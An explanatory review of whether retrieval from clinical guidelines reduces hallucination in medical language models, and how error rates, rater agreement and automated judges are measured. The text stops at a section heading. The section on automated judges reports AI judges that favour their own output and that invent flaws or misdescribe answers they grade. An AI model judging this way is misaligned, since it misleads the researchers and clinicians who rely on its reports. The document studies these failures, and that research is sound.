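# Does retrieval from clinical guidelines reduce hallucination in medical language models, and what error rate is safe enough?

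## How a language model answers from a clinical guideline

Medical language models are large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, that clinicians and patients use to answer questions about diagnosis and treatment. They write fluently whether or not the content is true, and some of what they state as fact is false or has no source. This is usually called hallucination. Since 2023 many developers have tried to reduce it with retrieval-augmented generation (retrieval for short), in which software searches a set of trusted documents for passages relevant to a question and gives the model those passages with the question. In medicine those documents are often clinical guidelines.

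An experiment can show whether a model makes fewer errors with the guideline than without it, but the same experiment cannot settle how few errors are safe enough. Suppose retrieval cuts wrong answers from 20 in 100 to 4 in 100. That is an 80% reduction, but a hospital that asks the system 1,000 questions a day would still get 40 wrong answers a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious the errors are, how many the staff catch, and how often the staff would have been wrong without the system.

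### What a guideline contains

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a professional society or health authority bases on research evidence to help clinicians and patients choose care. In the United Kingdom, the main publisher is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval system on 300 NICE guidelines, which averaged 9,611 words each.

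NICE advises doctors to consider using a catheter to dissolve a clot in the large veins of the pelvis and thigh if symptoms have lasted less than 14 days, the patient functions well, life expectancy is a year or more, and the risk of bleeding is low. The word "consider" indicates the strength of the recommendation, since NICE writes "offer" where the case for a treatment is stronger. The conditions define which patients it applies to, partly by numeric thresholds. A version without the 14-day limit would still sound like NICE but would apply to different patients.

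Much of a guideline's content is outside full sentences, with doses in tables, treatment sequences in flowcharts, and grades such as "Category 1" in labels inside paragraphs (Lin and Du, 2026, *From PDF to Evidence*).

Guidelines also change, so their dates matter. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, compared successive versions of guidelines and collected 1,709 changed recommendations. The largest group was additions, at 541. The changes also included 152 to dose or schedule, 149 to the strength or certainty of a recommendation, 116 to thresholds, and 169 that widened or narrowed the eligible population. Some changes reverse the advice. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan. The European Association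 of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering the drug for certain patients with advanced urothelial cancer, but the association removed its recommendations for the drug in 2025, after the US approval for that use was withdrawn.

A model that answers closed-book, with no documents supplied, can draw only on what it learned in training. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested this recall with 721 multiple-choice questions. Each offered the current recommendation, a superseded one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5, a 2025 model, chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the superseded one 15% of the time and a plausible wrong answer 2.9% of the time. Most of its mistakes were therefore advice that had once been correct, which is hard for a clinician to spot.

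Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declines gradually toward newer guidelines rather than dropping at the date when a model's training data ends. They suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) offers evidence for this from OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. The titles of older systematic reviews appeared in that data more often than the titles of recent ones. Retraining on newer text therefore only partly solves the problem, because when a new guideline is added, the training data will still contain more text about the old one, built up over years.

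### From the question to a cited answer

Suppose a guideline covers tarovexan, an invented blood thinner, and contains this table. Creatinine clearance is a measure of how well the kidneys work.

| Creatinine clearance (mL/min) | Tarovexan dose |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | 10 mg twice daily |
| 30 to 49 | 5 mg twice daily |
| Below 30 | Do not use |

A doctor asks what dose to give a 78-year-old woman whose clearance is 38. The answer is 5 mg twice daily.

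Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the guideline into chunks, passages short enough to search and pass to the model separately. Lewis and colleagues split at headings, divided any piece longer than 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours, and let adjoining pieces overlap by 50 tokens. Their 300 guidelines became 10,195 chunks. If a split falls just below the table's header, "30 to 49" and "5 mg twice daily" end up in a chunk that no longer shows which drug or measurement they belong to. Lin and Du avoid this by storing each row with its column headers. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (Li and Zhu, 2026) describes another remedy, which is to search small chunks but return the larger chunk around the match.

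Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers (2,048 of them in the best embedding model that Lewis and colleagues tried), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The doctor's question goes through the same model. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

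Here A · B is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |A| and |B| are the vectors' lengths. If the software first scales every vector to length 1, the denominator is 1 and the score is just the sum. In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and the dosing table at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage about diet at (0.96, −0.28) scores about 0.35 against the same question.

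A passage can score high because its topic is close to the question's, even if it doesn't apply to the patient. Lewis and colleagues illustrate a good match with a question about catheter treatment for a patient with a month of symptoms, paired with the NICE recommendation described above. The pair has a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.15 for a passage on hormone replacement therapy. But the recommendation is for symptoms of less than 14 days, so it doesn't apply to this patient.

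Vector search can also confuse drug names, because it represents similar drugs, such as two blood thinners, in similar ways. Many systems therefore run a keyword search alongside it, usually with a formula called BM25, which gives more weight to rarer words. The weight of a word is log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1), where N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the word. Among 10,195 chunks, a drug name like "Tarovexan" that appears in 5 has a weight of about 7.5, while a common word like "treatment" might appear in 5,000 and have a weight of about 0.7.

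The software then merges the two ranked lists. A common method gives each chunk a score of 1/(60 + rank) for each list and adds the two scores. A chunk ranked first by vector search and third by keyword search gets 1/61 + 1/63, or 0.032, and places above one ranked second and fortieth, which gets 0.026. Finally, a slower model reranks the leading candidates by reading each one together with the question, whereas vector search encodes them separately. Reranking brought most of the improvement in the NICE system, where the right chunk came first for 71.8% of test questions with vector search alone, 69.9% after merging with keyword search, and 81.0% after reranking.

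"Top five passages" means the five chunks with the highest final scores. The software gives the model only these chunks from the guideline. Lewis and colleagues found the right chunk among the top five for 98.2% of questions, but a language model had written each question from the chunk the search was meant to find. Real doctors' questions will not match the chunks as closely. Lin and Du searched guideline PDFs, including tables and flowcharts. The right page was in their top five for 87.9% of questions, and the exact table row, paragraph or flowchart step for 54.3%. That figure was 13.3% for questions that depended on a flowchart, largely because they had converted flowcharts in only one of 26 guidelines.

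The software now combines the question, the passages and some instructions into a prompt. The NICE system told the model to use only the supplied text and to reply that it had found no relevant guideline if the text did not help. The model can fail to follow such instructions, because nothing in the mechanism stops it from filling a gap with what it learned in training. If it answers correctly, it reads the row for 30 to 49, writes "5 mg twice daily" and cites the table.

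The citation also needs checking. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation from US heart and diabetes guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Most of the missing support was in the same guideline sections, and when the researchers searched them for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. The model had often quoted too little, so a clinician would still have to open the guideline to check the claim.

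### Putting the whole guideline in the prompt

GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, accepts up to a million tokens at once, and a NICE guideline of average length takes up a small fraction of that. Putting the whole guideline in the prompt avoids the errors that occur when a document is split badly into chunks or a search misses the relevant passage. But the 300 guidelines together contain nearly 2.9 million words, which exceeds the limit, so the system still needs a way to choose the right one.

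Giving a model more text can also make its answers worse. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini models material from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, either as full articles or as condensed excerpts. The models consistently did worse with the full articles. Earlier research cited in the paper found that models underuse details buried in long inputs and are distracted by related but irrelevant text. Guidelines contain a lot of such text by design. The complete tarovexan document would give the model three dosing rules, and perhaps others for children and for surgery, but only one fits the woman with a clearance of 38. An excerpt avoids this distraction if the search has found the right one.

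### Hallucination, omission and grounding

A hallucination is a claim, stated as fact, that contradicts the guideline or established medical knowledge, or has no support in either. An omission is a clinically necessary point that the answer leaves out. An answer is grounded if the passage given to the model, or the one the answer cites, supports it.

A claim can contradict the guideline or simply lack support in it. If the model tells the doctor to give this patient 10 mg, it contradicts the table. If it writes "5 mg twice daily, with food" and no passage mentions food, the last two words are unsupported, though they may well be true. A checker who has only the guideline will flag them even if the manufacturer's leaflet contains the same advice. Zhang and colleagues judge a claim against its quotations as fully supported, partially supported, not supported, or contradicted. A study that counts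 both unsupported and contradicted claims as hallucinations will report more of them than one that counts only contradictions. The rate also depends on whether the study counts claims or whole answers.

None of these verdicts covers omissions, because a checker can examine only what the answer states. For example, "5 mg twice daily" is correct and fully supported, but for a patient whose kidneys are getting worse, it leaves out that she must stop the drug once her clearance falls below 30.

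An answer can be faithful to its retrieved passage and still be wrong for the patient. Suppose the search misses the table and returns a sentence from the guideline's introduction that gives the usual adult dose as 10 mg twice daily. The model answers "10 mg twice daily" and quotes the sentence exactly, with a citation. Checking the answer against the passage would reveal no error, but the woman would get double her dose. Retrieving a superseded edition or another country's edition can produce the same result. Bergamaschi and colleagues found enough differences between the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice to write 731 patient scenarios around them. Researchers often report "faithfulness", the share of an answer's claims that follow from the retrieved text, but even a score of 99% doesn't show that the search retrieved the right text.

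### Early systems and what changed

Two projects from 2023 and 2024 established the approach that later work followed, and researchers still cite them often. Both used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date.

*Almanac*, a preprint by Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues (2023), describes a Stanford system of the same name that searched a curated list of medical websites, split articles into chunks of 1,000 tokens and kept only those with a similarity of at least 0.83 to the question. If no chunk qualified, the system instructed the model to reply that it had too little information. On 130 clinical questions, physicians scored Almanac 18 percentage points above ChatGPT for factuality. Its 4.8-point lead for completeness was not statistically significant, and the physicians preferred ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time. The published version, by Zakka, Shad and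 colleagues (2024), used 314 questions and ten raters, who preferred Almanac. The system gave correct citations for 91% of the questions. But Almanac and its rivals ran on different underlying models, so the comparison does not show how much retrieval contributed.

The hepatology study is easier to interpret. In 2024 Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues, in *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, put 20 questions about hepatitis C to GPT-4 Turbo, five times each, and changed one thing after another:

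| What the model received | Accurate answers | On questions about tables |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 43% | 28% |
| Plus the guideline as raw text | 67% | 44% |
| Plus clean-up, with tables as data files | 78% | 60% |
| Plus uniform structure, with tables as lists | 90% | 96% |
| Plus instructions for reading the text | 99% | 96% |

The system in this study put the whole guideline into the prompt, without chunking. This is called retrieval in the study, and people quote the result as retrieval raising accuracy from 43% to 99%. Of that 56-point gain, supplying the text accounted for 24 points, reformatting it for 23 and the instructions for 9. The sample was small, and the two hepatologists who graded the answers had written the questions, though they didn't know which set-up had produced each answer. They counted every inaccurate answer as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate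 in this study is 100% minus the accuracy rate.

*Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* (2025), a review of 67 medical retrieval studies by Miao, Zhao and colleagues, describes a move from passive retrieval, which runs a single fixed search for every question, to active retrieval. Zhang and colleagues had a language model choose guideline sections based on their summaries, and this method outperformed both vector and keyword search. *SafeLLM* (2026) gives the model less freedom. It picks one guideline, then the relevant sections, and extracts their wording verbatim. This prevents paraphrasing errors, but the system can still extract the wrong passage.

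Models have also improved, so retrieval has less to fix. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) reports a purpose-built eye-care system that scored about the same as GPT-5.2 and slightly below GPT-5.4. But models still do not always make full use of the text once they have it. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of their 14 models, the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. Its answers reflected the change in 98.0% of cases but incorporated it completely in 77.9%.

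## How errors in medical answers are counted

A medical language model has no single error rate, because the figure depends on what the researchers count as an error. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about lung disease and breathing problems to ChatGPT-5.5 and two other chatbots. They worded the questions as a patient would and supplied no guideline. Two respiratory physicians graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. Their grades for the same 150 ChatGPT-5.5 answers yield at least five error rates:

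| What counts as an error | Answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anything less than fully accurate and complete | 53 | 35.3% |
| Not clinically acceptable | 18 | 12.0% |
| Advice to seek care less urgently than the case required | 7 | 4.7% |
| Major safety error | 5 | 3.3% |
| Major factual error | 4 | 2.7% |

A clinically acceptable answer had to score at least 3 out of 4 for accuracy and completeness and at least 2 out of 3 for safety. It also had to contain no major error, name every essential warning sign and recommend care that was urgent enough. Major errors explain at most nine of the 18 failures, and fewer if any answer had both kinds, so at least half of the unacceptable answers failed for less obvious reasons, such as leaving out an important point.

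### Severity, reference standards and the mix of questions

Xiao and colleagues called a safety error major if it could reasonably change what a patient does and raise the risk of serious harm. Typical cases were false reassurance despite warning signs and unsupported advice about oxygen. These are high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on them. An answer can be a high-risk error without containing a false statement, for example if it explains asthma correctly but doesn't tell a patient who is too breathless to speak to call an ambulance.

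Graders also need a reference standard, a correct answer to compare with the model's. In the respiratory study, five clinicians wrote one for each question before any model answered, using guidelines and, where those were incomplete, consensus. They dropped ten candidate questions because they could not settle on a stable answer. The 12% therefore applies to questions that experts can agree on, which excludes some of what patients ask.

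Many benchmarks (standard test sets) instead use a rubric, a checklist of points that an answer should or should not contain. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics detect mistakes. A model planted one error in an otherwise unchanged answer, choosing from 13 types that included a wrong dose, a wrong threshold, a missed contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) and an omitted safeguard. The score often stayed the same, and in one example a dose a hundred times too high barely changed it. Rubrics detected errors best when a criterion named the specific fact to check, but nobody can write a criterion in advance for every mistake a model might make.

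The overall error rate depends on the mix of questions as well as on the grading. Xiao and colleagues chose equal numbers of low-risk questions, questions that needed a clinician within three days, and emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 gave unacceptable answers to 4%, 10% and 22% of these respectively, or 12% overall. If 90% of the questions to a real service were low-risk, 9% needed a clinician within three days and 1% were emergencies, the overall rate would be 4.7%, but patients with emergencies would still get an unacceptable answer 22% of the time.

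### Claims, answers and patients

A developer who reports errors per claim will usually publish a much lower figure than one who reports errors per answer. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong and an answer contains k claims, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^k

provided that errors are independent. With a 3% error rate per claim and eight claims per answer, this is 1 − 0.97^8, or about 22%.

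Errors are rarely independent, and clustering lowers the share of answers that contain one. A hundred such answers contain 800 claims, of which 24 are wrong. If each wrong claim is in a different answer, 24 answers contain an error. If the wrong claims come in threes, eight answers do, and if they fill whole answers, three do. Clustering is likely because one mistake can make several claims wrong. If the search returns the wrong row of the tarovexan table from the earlier example, the dose, the monitoring advice and the stopping rule may all be wrong.

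If 3% of answers are wrong and a patient asks ten questions during a course of treatment, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 26% if errors are independent. But errors may cluster, so that a patient with an unusual condition gets several wrong answers while most patients get none.

Some studies count errors in citations. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan, 2024) covers 500 references from chatbots that are now obsolete. The hallucination rate was 33.8% when judged by the references' titles and 61.6% by their relevance to the question.

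### Hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They had GPT-4 write notes, without retrieval, from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, so the transcripts were the reference standard. They tested 18 set-ups, most of which varied the prompt or workflow, on 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for support in the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript for clinically relevant content missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

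The two percentages have different denominators, the first being sentences in the notes and the second sentences in the much longer transcripts. Dividing both counts by the 450 notes makes them comparable:

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in transcripts |
| Published rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
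| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues counted an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. Xiao and colleagues required a risk of serious harm, which is a higher bar, so "major" errors in the two studies are not equivalent. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

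Their taxonomy divides hallucinations into four types. Fabrications, which have no basis in the transcript, made up 43%. Negations, in which the model denied a clinically relevant fact, made up 30%. In another 17% the model mixed in an unrelated topic, and in 10% it supplied a cause that nobody had stated. The taxonomy sorts omissions by whether the missing information concerns the current problem, the patient's history and medication, or the explanation and plan. More than half of the major omissions concerned the current problem.

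To grade risk, the team combined the likelihood of an error with its worst consequence, as makers of medical devices do. Consequences range from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several patients. The likelihood categories are coarse, and anything under 1% counts as "very low". If a hospital produced 1,000 notes a day, nine could contain a dangerous error and the likelihood would still count as "very low".

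The 1.47% also averages good and bad designs. One set-up, which made the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. One of the best produced three hallucinations in 25 notes, with no major omissions. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's product.

### Recommendations that could harm a patient

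The NOHARM benchmark measures what could happen if a doctor followed a model's advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) built it from 100 written consultations in which Stanford primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. They changed details to protect the patients. The cases cover ten specialties. For each case, specialists also approved ten variations that should not alter the advice, making 1,100 tasks.

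Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and physicians condensed these into 4,249 options. Three physicians rated each option from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means that the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 3 or less means that recommending the action is an error of commission. Scores of 1 and 9 indicate potential for severe harm, but an option counts as severe only if all three raters agree. Otherwise its severity drops one level.

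In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested giving the drug again with preventive medication. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer.

The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four retrieval-based clinical products. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The four retrieval products had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them. This is encouraging for retrieval, but as with Almanac, differences in the underlying models or instructions may explain part of the result.

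For comparison, the team scored a plan that recommended nothing, and it had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Such a plan can fail only by omission, so severe omissions were possible only in those cases. If the rate were calculated from those cases alone, each model's rate of severe omissions would be nearly three times as high.

The automated grader counted omissions strictly, often marking an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up that a doctor might arrange anyway. Wu and colleagues caution that the rates do not estimate how often patients would be harmed. They also combined errors into a score that weights mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because the weights kept the ranking of models stable, so the score does not imply that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a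 mild one.

Press coverage often quotes a different figure, 22.2%, from the paper's first version, which tested 31 models. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* also reports that the worst systems made more than 40 severe errors per 100 cases. If no model had severe errors in more than 22.2% of cases, those systems averaged nearly two severe errors per affected case. Forty errors scattered at random over 100 cases would affect about 33, so this is the kind of clustering described above.

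In a randomised study by the same team, 101 US generalist physicians wrote plans for the same cases. They scored higher with GPT-5.4 available than with conventional resources alone, but left out many of the model's appropriate suggestions.

### Zero errors and repeated runs

The absence of major omissions from 25 notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is approximately

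3 / n

If no major omissions are found in 25 notes, the true rate could still be as high as 12%, or about one note in eight. For 150 answers without an error, the upper limit would be 2%. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases if none contains an error, or about 4,700 if one does. Trials that compare a system with current care need a separate calculation.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but the 1,100 NOHARM tasks include 11 versions of each case. Results for versions of the same case had a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.85. A standard adjustment divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of versions per case and ρ is the correlation. This makes the 1,100 tasks equivalent to between 116 and 183 independent cases. If a model made no severe errors on any task, the upper limit on its severe error rate would be roughly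 2%, compared with 0.3% if all the tasks were independent.

Repeating a question adds little to the number of cases, but it shows whether the answer is stable. Xiao and colleagues repeated all 150 questions after about ten days. ChatGPT-5.5's share of acceptable answers fell only slightly, from 88.0% to 86.7%, but nine pairs of answers differed enough to change what a patient might do, and one of those pairs was contradictory. Stable answers are not necessarily good ones, since a model can repeat the same bad advice.

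*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the harm of omissions from 0 to 4, averages five runs for some of its scenarios. One model's average of 0.2 in a scenario suggests four harmless answers and one with a mild omission. A single run would probably have missed that omission. Researchers can report the average error rate over runs or the share of questions on which any run failed. The share is never lower than the average, and it rises with the number of runs.

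### How far human raters agree

Raw agreement between raters is misleading when errors are rare. If two physicians each flagged 3% of answers at random, they would agree on 94% of them, nearly always because neither had flagged anything. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so two physicians rating at random would be expected to score 0. The raters in the respiratory study reached very high scores of 0.86 for clinical acceptability and 0.91 for major safety errors. They had detailed definitions and had practised on 70 other answers. Raters are also supposed not to know which system wrote an answer, but this can fail, as it did in a German study of oral cancer questions.

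Agreement drops when definitions are broader and raters are more varied. Farrow and colleagues asked 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, whether planted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers saw each pair of answers and agreed on 69.2% of the pairs.

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so differences in individual strictness were not the main reason. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good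 or bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones.

The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer and more complete test questions could therefore reduce some disagreement, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Small differences between two systems' error rates may still reflect who happened to grade the borderline answers.

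### Automated judges

Physicians' time is expensive, so many studies use an automated judge, a language model that scores whole answers in place of a human rater. This can work on a well-defined task. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge that sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (κ = 0.852) and was no more lenient or strict than they were overall. The NOHARM grader, which matches a model's recommendations to a list, agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other (0.804 against 0.784).

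Omissions are harder for judges to detect. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compares a judge with a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee on 640 answers about eye problems. The judge agreed with the senior doctor more than the trainee did on accuracy (0.788 against 0.664), but less on completeness (0.436 against 0.572). This is a serious weakness if most severe errors are omissions, as they were in NOHARM. Using several judges may not solve it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the judges' votes improved agreement only a little.

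*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) summarises research showing that judges can also be biased towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own output. A judge from the same model family as the system under test may share its gaps in knowledge and so miss its mistakes, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026). That review also describes judges that invented flaws or misdescribed the answer they were grading. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, a judge was more lenient than rheumatologists, with average scores 0.1 to 0.5 points higher on a three-point scale, though the comparison covered only ten cases.

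One way to detect self-preference, a model's tendency to grade its own answers more favorably, is to keep the answer fixed and change only the judge, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does. Wu and colleagues ran a similar check and found that OpenAI's models still scored highest when Claude or Gemini did the grading. A judge's preference for length or style could especially distort comparisons of retrieval, because guideline text and citations make answers look different.

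If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Applied to error rates, it is

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

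If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 4% of answers, the true error rate is (0.04 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.87, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 answers, the judge would catch 103 of about 115 errors. It would also flag 3% of the 9,885 correct answers, or 297, so nearly three quarters of its 400 flags would be mistaken. Verifiers, which check individual claims against retrieved passages, raise false alarms for the same reason.

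When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate would be zero, and at 0.98 it would be 2.3%. To measure a specificity of 0.97 to within one percentage point, physicians would have to check about 1,100 correct answers. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, which a judge's raw score leaves out.

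An uncorrected judge can also make retrieval look less effective than it is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a true fall in errors from 20% to 2% would appear as a fall from 20.4% to 4.7%, so a tenfold reduction would look like a reduction of about fourfold.

Correcting for the judge's errors can mislead if researchers measure its accuracy on one system's answers and apply it to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with multiple-choice exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09, barely better than chance, for another's. Using the same accuracy figures for both models sometimes reversed their ranking, with a confidence interval that made the wrong ranking look certain. A study comparing answers with and without a guideline therefore needs physicians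 to check the judge on both sets.

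## Tests of the same model with and without the guideline

The fairest way to test retrieval is to ask the same model each question twice, once without reference material and once with passages from the guideline, and to change nothing else. The difficulty of the questions and the model's general ability are then the same in both runs, so neither can explain a difference in scores. Many studies compare different models instead. *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues, 2026) compares a system with guideline retrieval to other medical language models. The system with retrieval scored higher, but the guideline and the choice of underlying model could each explain some of the lead.

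A paired test can also show harm. Suppose that retrieval corrects b answers and spoils c others, out of n questions. The error rate falls by

(b − c) / n

and a fall can hide some new errors. If retrieval made no difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to have changed for better or worse, as with a coin toss. The test of significance therefore depends only on how unevenly the b + c changed answers split, which lets a fairly small set of questions detect a large effect.

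### A German guideline on oral cancer

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) ran a paired test on the German guideline for cancer of the oral cavity, a 156-page document from March 2021. Two surgeons, an oncologist and a medical informatician developed 50 questions on 17 topics, from risk factors to rehabilitation. Of these, 22 asked for facts, 17 asked for a recommendation and its strength, 6 asked for a decision that drew on several parts of the guideline, and 5 described a patient. Two reviewers took the reference answers from the guideline.

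The five base models were GPT-5 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received the same instructions with and without the guideline. The search worked much like the NICE system described earlier and passed five chunks to the model. The right section was among these chunks for 92% of questions.

An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, then scored one response per question from each set-up. It was given the question, the reference answer and the response, but not told which model wrote the response or whether that model had the guideline. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged a hallucination if any claim contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or included made-up specifics.

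| Base model | Accuracy, closed-book | Accuracy with guideline | Gain | Answers with a hallucination, closed-book | With guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 | 28% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 | 64% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 | 36% | 4% |
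| All five | | | 0.64 | 42% | 4% |

Each percentage is based on 50 answers, so GPT-5 hallucinated in 14 answers without retrieval and 2 with it. At worst, retrieval corrected all 14 and introduced hallucinations into 2 answers that had none. If retrieval had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, so the fall is almost certainly real on this judge's scoring. The remaining rate is much less certain, because 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%.

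The pooled accuracy gain was 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). Weaker models gained most, and the gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant on their own. This is partly because stronger models had less room to improve. GPT-5 started at 4.18 out of 5, so it could gain at most 0.82 points. But the three weaker models also closed more of their gap to a perfect score (52% to 59%) than GPT-5 (37%) or DeepSeek (39%) did.

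This pattern was less clear in a second set of 25 questions on the same guideline. DeepSeek started from a lower closed-book score of 3.68 and gained 1.24 points, as much as Mistral and GPT-OSS. GPT-5 again gained the least, but its gain of 0.64 points was now statistically significant. Across the five models, the gain was 1.11 points, and hallucinations fell from 32% to 1%. In a pilot with 20 questions from another German guideline, on jaw necrosis caused by drugs that slow bone loss, the gain was 1.07 points and hallucinations fell from 40% to 4%.

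The table also shows how far an unpaired comparison can mislead. GPT-5 with the guideline scored 0.83 points above the average of the four other models without it. Nearly two thirds of that lead came from the better model, since GPT-5 was already 0.53 points ahead without the guideline. Someone who tested only those five set-ups might credit the whole lead to retrieval.

Retrieval also shortened the answers from an average of 484 words to 264, and a shorter answer has fewer chances for error. If every word carried the same risk, the shorter length alone would lower the hallucination rate from 42% to about 26%. The observed rate was 4%, so most of the fall must have another cause. Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length and still found that retrieval cut the odds of a hallucination by 94%.

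### Failed blinding and a conflicting first round

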